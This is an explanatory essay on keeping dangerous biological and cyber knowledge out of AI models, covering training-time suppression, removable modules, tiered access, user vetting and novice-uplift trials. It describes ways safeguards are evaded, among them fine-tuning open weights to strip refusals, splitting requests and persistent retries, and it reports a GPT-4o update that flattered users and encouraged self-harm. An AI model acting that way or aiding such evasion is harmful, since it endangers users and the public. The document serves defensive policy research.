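They first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus, and pretrained on the rest. Then they used the most clearly medical of the removed documents against the model. An ordinary training step changes the weights θ to lower the penalty L on the text. In simplified form,

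θ ← θ − η∇L

where η sets the size of the step and ∇L is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way on medical text, whose penalty is M:

θ ← θ + cη∇M

This makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The multiplier c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps increased compute by about 2%.

To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without any filter. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

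| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression during pretraining increased the training needed for relearning about 20-fold over filtering alone, while unlearning afterwards increased it about 1.5-fold. The unlearning method scrambles the model's processing of medical text, so the two methods differ in more than timing. A closer comparison applied suppression's backward steps to the finished 521-million-parameter model. This increased the training needed for relearning by only about 5%, compared with 13.5-fold for the same steps during pretraining.

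Two million tokens is still only about ten textbooks. By the usual rule of thumb for computing needs, an attacker who had found good settings could train the largest model on that much text in about a minute with a single modern chip. The advantage also depended on the test. After fine-tuning past this point, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered one.

How ignorant a model seemed was a poor guide to how well that ignorance would survive fine-tuning. In some runs, pretraining and suppression shared the training algorithm's running averages of past steps. Those models looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Their performance in biology had also suffered badly.

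Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression started while keeping the number of suppression steps fixed. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through training made relearning 16 times as hard as filtering alone did, compared with 13.5 times for starting at the beginning, but the later start did more damage to biology. They suggest that early in training a model may not yet process medicine separately from other subjects, so early suppression affects all of them at once. Suppression seems to become selective sooner in larger models.

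Each setting had only one pretraining run, and results for medicine may not hold for weapons biology. Still, the results suggest that the best timing depends on the intervention. Delaying a filter is different because the model learns the unwanted text in the meantime, and Glarou and Jaggi note that Rathi and Radford found that delay weakened their own filter.

### Why pretraining has no supervisor

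Suppression every 50 steps is a little like regular visits from a supervisor, except that Glarou and Jaggi fixed the schedule and the documents in advance. Each suppression step happens whether or not the model has learned any medicine since the last one.

In a narrow sense, pretraining is all correction, since the algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights. A supervising toxicologist, by contrast, watches a trainee treat a patient, judges whether the treatment was right, and steps in if it wasn't. A model in pretraining only predicts what other people wrote, without treating or answering anyone, and its predictions are scored against that text even where it contains terrible advice. If the next word in a poisoner's instructions is the name of a chemical, the correct prediction is that chemical.

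A fellowship relaxes supervision when a doctor shows competence. Developers could partly imitate this by saving and testing copies of the model during training, then introducing harmful subjects when a copy passes, instead of at a fixed point 20% of the way through training. One possible test comes from Sam's team, which checked how well a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity. If larger models are ready sooner, as Glarou and Jaggi suspect, a percentage chosen on a small model could be wrong for a large one. Neither team tried using a test result to decide when to introduce harmful subjects.

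Responsive supervision becomes possible after pretraining, when the model writes its own answers and people or other models judge them. It suits tendencies such as abusive writing, which Li's team could reduce after pretraining, much better than it suits dangerous knowledge, which the model has already learned by then. In the DETER experiments, later correction did little to slow relearning.

The judge can also miss problems. A toxicologist who overlooks a trainee's mistake leaves it uncorrected, but an automatic grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes it more common. Even sound corrections may have only shallow effects. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a response. Further training on harmless material can then weaken those effects.

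## Who may use the dangerous knowledge: access in levels

Someone has to decide who may enter a maximum-containment laboratory. The developer of a model that has learned something dangerous has to make a similar decision about who may use that knowledge. It can give access to everyone, to no one, or only to people it has reason to trust.

### Levels for microbes, checks for people

American laboratories work to four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health set out in a joint manual. Level 1 covers microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and staff can handle them on an open bench. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella, and the laboratory restricts entry during work. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so air has to flow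 into the room and not out of it. Level 4 covers Ebola and similar viruses, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through the gloves of a sealed cabinet.

A biosafety level depends on the microbe and the procedure, so the United States checks staff separately. To work with select agents, which are microbes and toxins on an official list, a person must first pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. A serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or a past committal to a mental institution rules a person out. Since 2012 the rules have also required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess each person's suitability both before and after giving access. The US Army goes further with a reliability programme modelled on the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. Officials review medical and personnel records, interview the candidate and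 test for drugs, and supervisors must report worrying changes in behaviour.

### Does vetting predict misuse?

In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a reliability programme like the Army's for every laboratory with select agents. The board found little evidence that such measures identify people who will later misuse their access, and it thought they would burden research considerably. It preferred to strengthen the existing checks and encourage colleagues to speak up.

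That evidence would be very hard to collect. So few laboratory workers attack anyone that even a study of everyone with access to select agents might not include a single case.

The rarity of attackers also limits what any test can do. A 2003 National Research Council review of lie detectors for screening government staff gave the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a fairly accurate test. If the examiners set it to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people will fail too, so only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they set it so that only about 40 people fail, 8 of the 10 spies will pass.

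Data filters have the same problem with rare dangerous text, and the same formula describes it. For half of those who fail the test to be actual spies, it could wrongly fail only 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 0.08%. Mistakes in screening people can do more harm than mistakes in filtering data, because a scientist who wrongly fails may lose their career, while a developer can replace a harmless document that was removed.

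The arithmetic is a weaker argument against checks when a failed check leads to a conversation instead of a dismissal. Checks may also deter people from applying, and a list of those who failed would not include them.

### Three insiders

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, and the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's medical records at a court's request. It concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that officials could have found out about it if they had looked.

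In the second case, a California jury in 2002 convicted Kristin Rossum, a toxicologist at the San Diego County medical examiner's office, of murdering her husband with fentanyl. Fentanyl and other drugs were missing from her laboratory.

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of those tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker.

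Better screening might have helped in the Ivins case, since the warning signs were on file. But the panel reviewed those signs already knowing whom it was looking for. Many people with a troubled psychiatric history never hurt anyone, and a rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would also exclude many of them. Rossum and Williams had more ordinary motives, a failing marriage and money respectively, which can develop long after someone has passed a background check. In both cases, monitoring what left the building more closely might have helped more than better predicting who would take it.

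We can't use three cases to estimate how often vetting fails, because nobody has counted the people who would have done harm if vetting had not kept them out.

### Permission by purpose

British law on terrorist material requires no vetting in advance. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it is a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist and, since 2019, to view it online. Anyone with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the 2019 amendment states that academic research and journalism count. Once a defendant offers enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Courts have limited the offence to material that gives practical help, such as instructions, so it doesn't cover propaganda that merely encourages terrorism. Spreading such propaganda can be a separate offence.

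A scholar therefore needs no licence to hold a terrorist manual, but may have to explain it to the police. In 2008 officers arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham who was researching terrorism, over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded from an American government website. The police held him for six days, released him without charge, and later paid him £20,000 to settle his claim. The law's present wording would help someone like Sabir in court, but it might not prevent the arrest. Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, advises them to register such research and keep the material on a dedicated server, so that the police can ask the university first.

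This system avoids turning away thousands of innocent people. But anyone can easily claim a legitimate purpose, and there seems to be no study of how well police and courts distinguish scholars from sympathisers. The system also depends on the state being able to punish people later, which does little good if the harm is a pandemic.

### Levels for training data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded access to the data used to train biological AI models. The tiers are called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), after laboratory biosafety levels. A dataset's level depends on how much it would help a model learn something dangerous, so an experiment in a level 3 laboratory need not produce BDL-3 data.

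| Level | Data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Proof of identity, with a physical security key |
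| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the specific use |
| BDL-4 | The same kinds of data on altered viruses that are worse than natural ones and could cause a human pandemic | Screening of the person beforehand |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and staff check the results before release. English researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study health records. For dangerous data, the rules would also bar users from taking away the weights of any model trained there. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such an environment works for very large training runs.

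Several of the proposed controls are meant to detect suspicious conduct rather than predict it. For example, software would flag a user who downloads an unusual amount of data, or who does so in the week before leaving a job. Decoy datasets would alert the provider when someone opened them. These measures fit the Williams case better than an interview does, but they have the same base-rate problem. Most people who download a lot of data before changing jobs are presumably finishing a project, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that providers don't yet know what normal activity looks like.

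The legal framework would cover only newly created data, partly because existing viral sequences are already public. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that other people can use the data still online to fine-tune models whose developers left virology out. Maiwald, whose team fine-tuned protein models this way, is also a co-author.

The plan depends on new laboratory measurements being more dangerous than the old sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues think they are, because it is hard to work out from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a person. They add that some models predict viral fitness from sequences only, and that the levels would need revision if sequences alone proved sufficient. Maiwald's results also complicate the plan, because measurements of non-viral proteins, which BDL-0 would leave open, restored much of a filtered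 model's skill with viral ones. Researchers could test the levels directly by training matched models with and without each kind of data, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for such work.

Under the proposal, an independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The proposal draws on lessons from the NIH's committees on access to human genetic data, which can take months to answer and whose decisions scientists can rarely appeal. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, get a review by a guaranteed deadline, and be able to appeal to someone neutral.

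### The COVID-19 objection

Even a fast review might be too slow in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal, considers what would have happened if the proposal had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and within weeks laboratories were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Much of that work would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

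*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in *Science*, recommends expert panels that could lift the restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far COVID-19 would spread. A panel would have had to decide without that information, and it might not yet have met when the decision was needed.

The objection is serious for the laboratory studies but weaker for the genome, because a genome sequence would be BDL-1, which requires little more than a registered account. GISAID, an international database that scientists used heavily during the pandemic, already required registration.

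One remedy would be to lift restrictions automatically when a new virus starts to infect people, and restore them only if the board votes to do so. This would remove the wait for a committee, but it would also irreversibly release some data about the kind of virus the levels are meant to cover.

### Levels for tools

Someone who can't get the data may still be able to use a model that was trained on it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort these tools into four levels of risk. A program that predicts whether two proteins will stick together is at level 1. A program trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to confirm what different variants do, is at level 4.

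Access also depends on whether users receive a copy of the model or use it on the developer's server, because the developer can monitor and cut off only the latter group.

| Risk | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
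| 4 (high) | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

For the basic check, a developer might confirm an institutional email address. To establish a person's reason for access, it could hold a video call, look at identity documents and search for their publications. To confirm a specific project, it would ask for grant papers or speak to a colleague. Companies that make custom DNA often run more checks than this before they fill a risky order.

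These checks establish who someone is and whether their work is real, but not what they intend. Ivins, a published anthrax researcher at a government laboratory, would have passed all of them. The checks should be much better at keeping out people with no connection to science, who are far more numerous, though an outsider can borrow or steal an insider's account.

The checks also favour well-known institutions. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello consulted worried about legitimate scientists in poorer countries and newer organisations, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. Server access helps such scientists because it spares them the cost of powerful computers, but academics may have little reason to set it up. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same Virginia academic, says promotion committees have only recently begun to reward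 open-source software, and most would give no credit for a model with controlled access.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a similar scheme based on the checks banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their own staff and take responsibility for vetting them. The paper argues that checking the content of requests works badly in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. The scheme would still screen outputs as a second layer and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's declared research.

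### Training dangerous knowledge into a removable part

All these schemes control access to a model that contains the dangerous knowledge. Another approach is to build the model so that the developer can remove that knowledge.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method called Selective Gradient Masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject. Write the model's weights as two groups, θ_keep for the main part and θ_remove for the reserved part. When the model trains on a text with the target label, the algorithm works out the usual corrections but applies them only to the reserved part:

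θ_remove ← θ_remove − η∇L, while θ_keep stays the same.

When text is confidently labeled harmless, the algorithm switches off the reserved part of the model, so the main part learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model as usual. At the end, the developer sets every weight in the reserved part, θ_remove, to zero.

The method is designed to tolerate labelling mistakes, which badly weaken filters. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, dangerous text that nobody labelled also tends to change that part most. The team tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a model with 64 million parameters trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled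 amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, the team trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. It compared its masking method with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but less than the weakly filtered one. Its general knowledge was slightly poorer, which the team equates to losing about 5% of the computing power.

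The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring biology performance to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than for the weak one (85 million). A model that had gone through unlearning after training needed only 13 million. The original corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two-thirds of that amount.

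With perfect labels, filtering would do at least as well as Shilov and colleagues' method, and they don't claim otherwise. Their models were also too small to answer questions about dangerous biology, so the results show only how well the models predicted text.

### Several models from one training run

A company might want one version of a model for virologists, another for security teams, and a third for everyone else. Filtering can produce these versions, but each needs its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a reserved part to several subjects at once. Its method is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

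Each layer has a large core and a small module for each restricted subject. If h is what enters the layer, its output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, training switches on the core and the virology module. It always adjusts the module but adjusts the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text it adjusts the core, and occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the core works either way. To serve a customer, the developer turns on the modules that the customer may use.

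The core therefore learns some virology. Adjusting it less often would separate the subjects more cleanly, but could make the model worse at virology even with the module on.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced five versions, one with every module off and four with a single module on. These versions performed about as well as five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing to train. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

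A simpler method did as well as GRAM in the main comparison. It trains the core on filtered text first and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject. GRAM did better when the team turned on several subjects together, and when half of the training data had no labels. In the test with missing labels, the models made by filtering and by the simpler method did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model would 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM.

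Even at 60%, the model is far from ignorant. Most of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other text. Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap widens in larger models because specialist knowledge makes up more of the difference there. Their relearning test also used only about half a million tokens per subject, or two or three textbooks, and an attacker could easily find more. The team hasn't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

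### One model, two names

Anthropic offers its most capable products at two levels of access. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

The arrangement began in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Less than three months earlier, the company had restricted a model of the same class to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a request triggers one of Fable 5's safeguards, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average,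 and acknowledged that some of those requests would be harmless.

The share was much higher for biologists, because at first the safeguards caught almost every question about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules in August and cut these interventions by about 85%. Virology and toxicology stayed restricted, so a doctor who treats poisonings is among the people most likely to get the weaker model. Safeguards also affected work outside the restricted subjects. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to attacks.

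Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says are meant to fit a team's work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that they accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. OpenAI is building a similar program for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open only to selected institutions and takes their biosafety and security controls into account.

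A gate has several advantages over a removable module. Anthropic could loosen its biology rules in a few weeks, without retraining the model. A gate can also give a customer access to part of a subject, whereas a module turns all of virology on or off. And a gate works on a finished model of any size, while nobody has shown that modules work in a model as large as Fable.

### If the weights leak or the screening errs

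The designs differ most in what happens when something goes wrong.

| Design | If someone gets the weights | If a wrongdoer passes the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards around one model | The full ability is there | The company can watch and cut the user off |
| Modules, all on one server | The full ability is there | The user has only the subjects that are on |
| Module deleted before release | An attacker has to teach the subject again | Nobody has access to approve |
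| Data in a trusted research environment | A model trained there still contains what it learned | Staff check what leaves |

Fable's safeguards rely on separate programs that flag risky requests. A thief who copied the weights would have no reason to copy those programs too, so a stolen Fable would in effect be a stolen Mythos. A user who gets past the safeguards creates the same problem on a smaller scale. This concern led the government to restrict Fable in June. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The government has since lifted the restriction.

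Deleting a module removes this danger, at least until someone fine-tunes the model. But GRAM saves money by serving every customer from one system, and a thief who broke into that system could take all the modules and switch them on. A developer could keep the modules on separate machines, though this would be less efficient. If it also published the core for download, it would have to protect the modules indefinitely. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each module had only 49 million parameters, so a stolen one would be easy to copy and could restore the missing subject to any copy of the public model.

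Removing the module also prevents users from tricking the model into revealing the knowledge stored there, which a gate can't guarantee. But Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply that knowledge by pasting in a paper on the subject.

If screening approves the wrong person, a gate still lets the company see every request. If someone like Williams obtained Mythos through an honest employer, Anthropic might notice the misuse and close the account, though he would keep any attack program the model had already written for him. A laboratory that approved the same person for a downloaded model would probably never find out about the misuse. Modules also limit the damage, because a virologist who turned out to be dishonest would have no access to the cybersecurity module. A company could use both by creating a module for each subject and monitoring everyone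 who has one switched on.

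## Where a model differs from a trainee

A human profession can check the people it trains, because they are the ones who will use the knowledge. Supervisors in a toxicology fellowship, for example, can judge the ethics of a doctor who will later handle poisons. A developer that trains a model to behave well learns nothing about the model's users, so every access scheme for models has to check the person who asks for the knowledge.

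All practices that rely on the learner's character, such as security clearances, ethics lessons and signed pledges, are less effective for a model than for a trainee. Even a model with no harmful tendencies could help a poisoner who claims to be writing a novel.

In this respect a model is more like a pharmacist than a graduate. Pharmacists routinely give dangerous substances to strangers and protect the public by judging each request. They refuse forged prescriptions, call the doctor when a dose looks wrong, and notice when a customer comes back too soon. A model can likewise refuse a request, ask about its purpose, or answer only the harmless part.

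A pharmacist has a doctor's prescription and often a record of earlier purchases, while a model usually has only what the user typed, which the user can easily make up. A user who is refused can also try another company's model or split the request into parts that look innocent.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices hard problems relevant to biosecurity. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, despite the models' safeguards. Those models dated from 2025, and some developers have since become much stricter. The participants were also answering test questions and showed no sign of planning to hurt anyone, so a careful human expert might have helped them too.

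Judgement may work better when a company can look at a user's conduct as a whole. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar users it missed.

### Rare failures and many copies

Professions certify people on fairly small samples of their work, such as a few hundred patients or a couple of thousand calls. That is usually enough, because each person sees very few of the worst cases. If one call in a million to a poison centre came from a poisoner, a nurse who took 2,000 calls a year would speak to one every 500 years on average.

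A model with the same error rate as a trainee would do far more damage because so many more people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Suppose they all used one model, and one in a million of them wanted help with something terrible and tried ten times a week. Those 700 people would make 7,000 attempts a week, and a model that refused 99.9% of them would still help seven times.

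Persistence makes this worse. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A pharmacist would recognise the customer long before the thousandth visit, but a model may start each conversation afresh unless the company keeps track of earlier attempts. Pharmacists also make different mistakes from one another, while a wording that works once on a model will probably work again, on every copy and for anyone who hears about it.

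Copying also makes repairs faster. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI went back to the previous version. A profession that discovered a common error among its members would have to retrain thousands of people, and would not reach all of them.

### Retraining someone else's model

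OpenAI could roll back its update because it had kept the weights. It can't do that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Anyone with a copy can keep it and retrain it.

A criminal who wants a toxicologist's help has to bribe, threaten or persuade one, who may refuse and call the police. Even if that works, the criminal gets only one toxicologist's help. By contrast, retraining a downloaded model needs no consent, and the retrained model is easy to share. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

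So a developer can't rely on an open-weight model's good conduct on release day, and filtering only raises the price of misuse.

Developers sometimes argue that a release does little harm if equally helpful models are already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning a biological attack on paper. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. The argument also has a weakness, because if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, increases that each look negligible can add up to a large rise in total risk.

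### A graduate with a library

Leaving a subject out of a course protects the public only if graduates don't read about it on their own. In 1964, the US government's Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory tested how far good graduates could get by asking two physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. One later left and another joined. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the "Nth Country Experiment", they finished a credible design in about three years. One of them later learned that the weapon would have been roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

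Secrecy therefore delayed these physicists by about three years, and they chose the harder of two known designs partly because it was more interesting. Unlike the wartime designers, they knew that such a weapon was possible and had twenty years of published research on related subjects.

When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the experiment's overseer suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. A library is much more useful to someone who knows what to look for and can tell good sources from bad ones. Current models have a great deal of general scientific knowledge and can read in minutes what took the physicists months. A filtered model with a search tool is therefore closer to those physicists than to a layperson.

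A model's ignorance should still slow misuse in a few situations. The material may be impossible to look up, as with unpublished measurements of a virus. Published accounts may conflict, and a model trained on little of the field may not be able to identify the correct one. In the biology experiments, researchers gave the filtered models the right abstract, so the models didn't have to find it among many wrong ones. A model that lacks the knowledge also has to search for it, and a company that runs the search tool can log queries and block pages. The company can't monitor what a model recalls from its weights in the same way. None of this helps much when someone runs a downloaded model with their own search tool.

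### Know-how that isn't in the library

The physicists at Livermore could communicate with their overseers only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the wrong track. Experts pass on a good deal through such cues. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that people carry with them and that words, equations and diagrams don't contain. They argue that it matters so much to nuclear weapons that the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb if designers stopped work and trained no successors.

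Human fields benefit from this barrier without having designed it. They can print fairly frank textbooks because a reader still needs practice, usually in a laboratory where other people see the work. A model that could coach a beginner through that practice at home would remove both the barrier and the chance that other people would notice.

Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but probably doesn't stop. Livermore is one of his examples. When it opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything that the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock over the tower that held the device. Inexperience wasn't the only reason, because they were also trying new designs. Pakistan reportedly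 received blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and Dennis thinks this barely sped up its programme.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the usual example of a private group rather than a government. It had tens of thousands of followers, scientists among its recruits and hundreds of millions of dollars (CTC Sentinel, 2026). In March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, far fewer than such an attack might have killed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive by any non-state group, but the programme caused no known deaths.

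Aum is weaker evidence for the barrier than people often suggest. The cult made the Tokyo sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid, so the low death toll reflects haste as well as lack of skill. A group that can make any sarin has also already overcome much of the difficulty.

What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and now comes in a machine that laboratories buy. Some know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues this about teaching, and uses models to put expert tutors' unspoken habits into words for beginners. The same approach may not work for delicate manual tasks.

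Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no document covers takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. If they are right, much of the reassurance from nuclear history doesn't carry over to biology, because a beginner in biology doesn't need a reactor. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about the simplest routes.

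### Can a model coach a beginner?

Researchers call the extra ability a model gives its user "uplift". By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. That made it urgent to find out whether beginners could turn such answers into results.

Models helped novices somewhat with tasks done on a computer. Zhang's team recruited 57 novices, gave them up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts took. The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. Models working alone often did better than novices with models, which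 suggests that the novices were lowering the models' scores.

The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. A random half could use the leading models of mid-2025 with the usual safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. The only teaching was safety training and a short course on using models.

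| What novices did | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% correct | about 17% correct |
| Kept human cells alive and growing (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, five of them without models. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimates that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with models also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

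These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices kept cells alive without a model or a teacher, which surprised the researchers and fits Jia's view of basic skills. But very few could do the whole sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything. However, they had only 156 hours each, or about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined attacker could take a year.

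Bad advice from models contributed to the failures, along with poor manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having asked for the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them, often because a model gave bad advice. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

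Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to use the 2025 result as a guide to current models.

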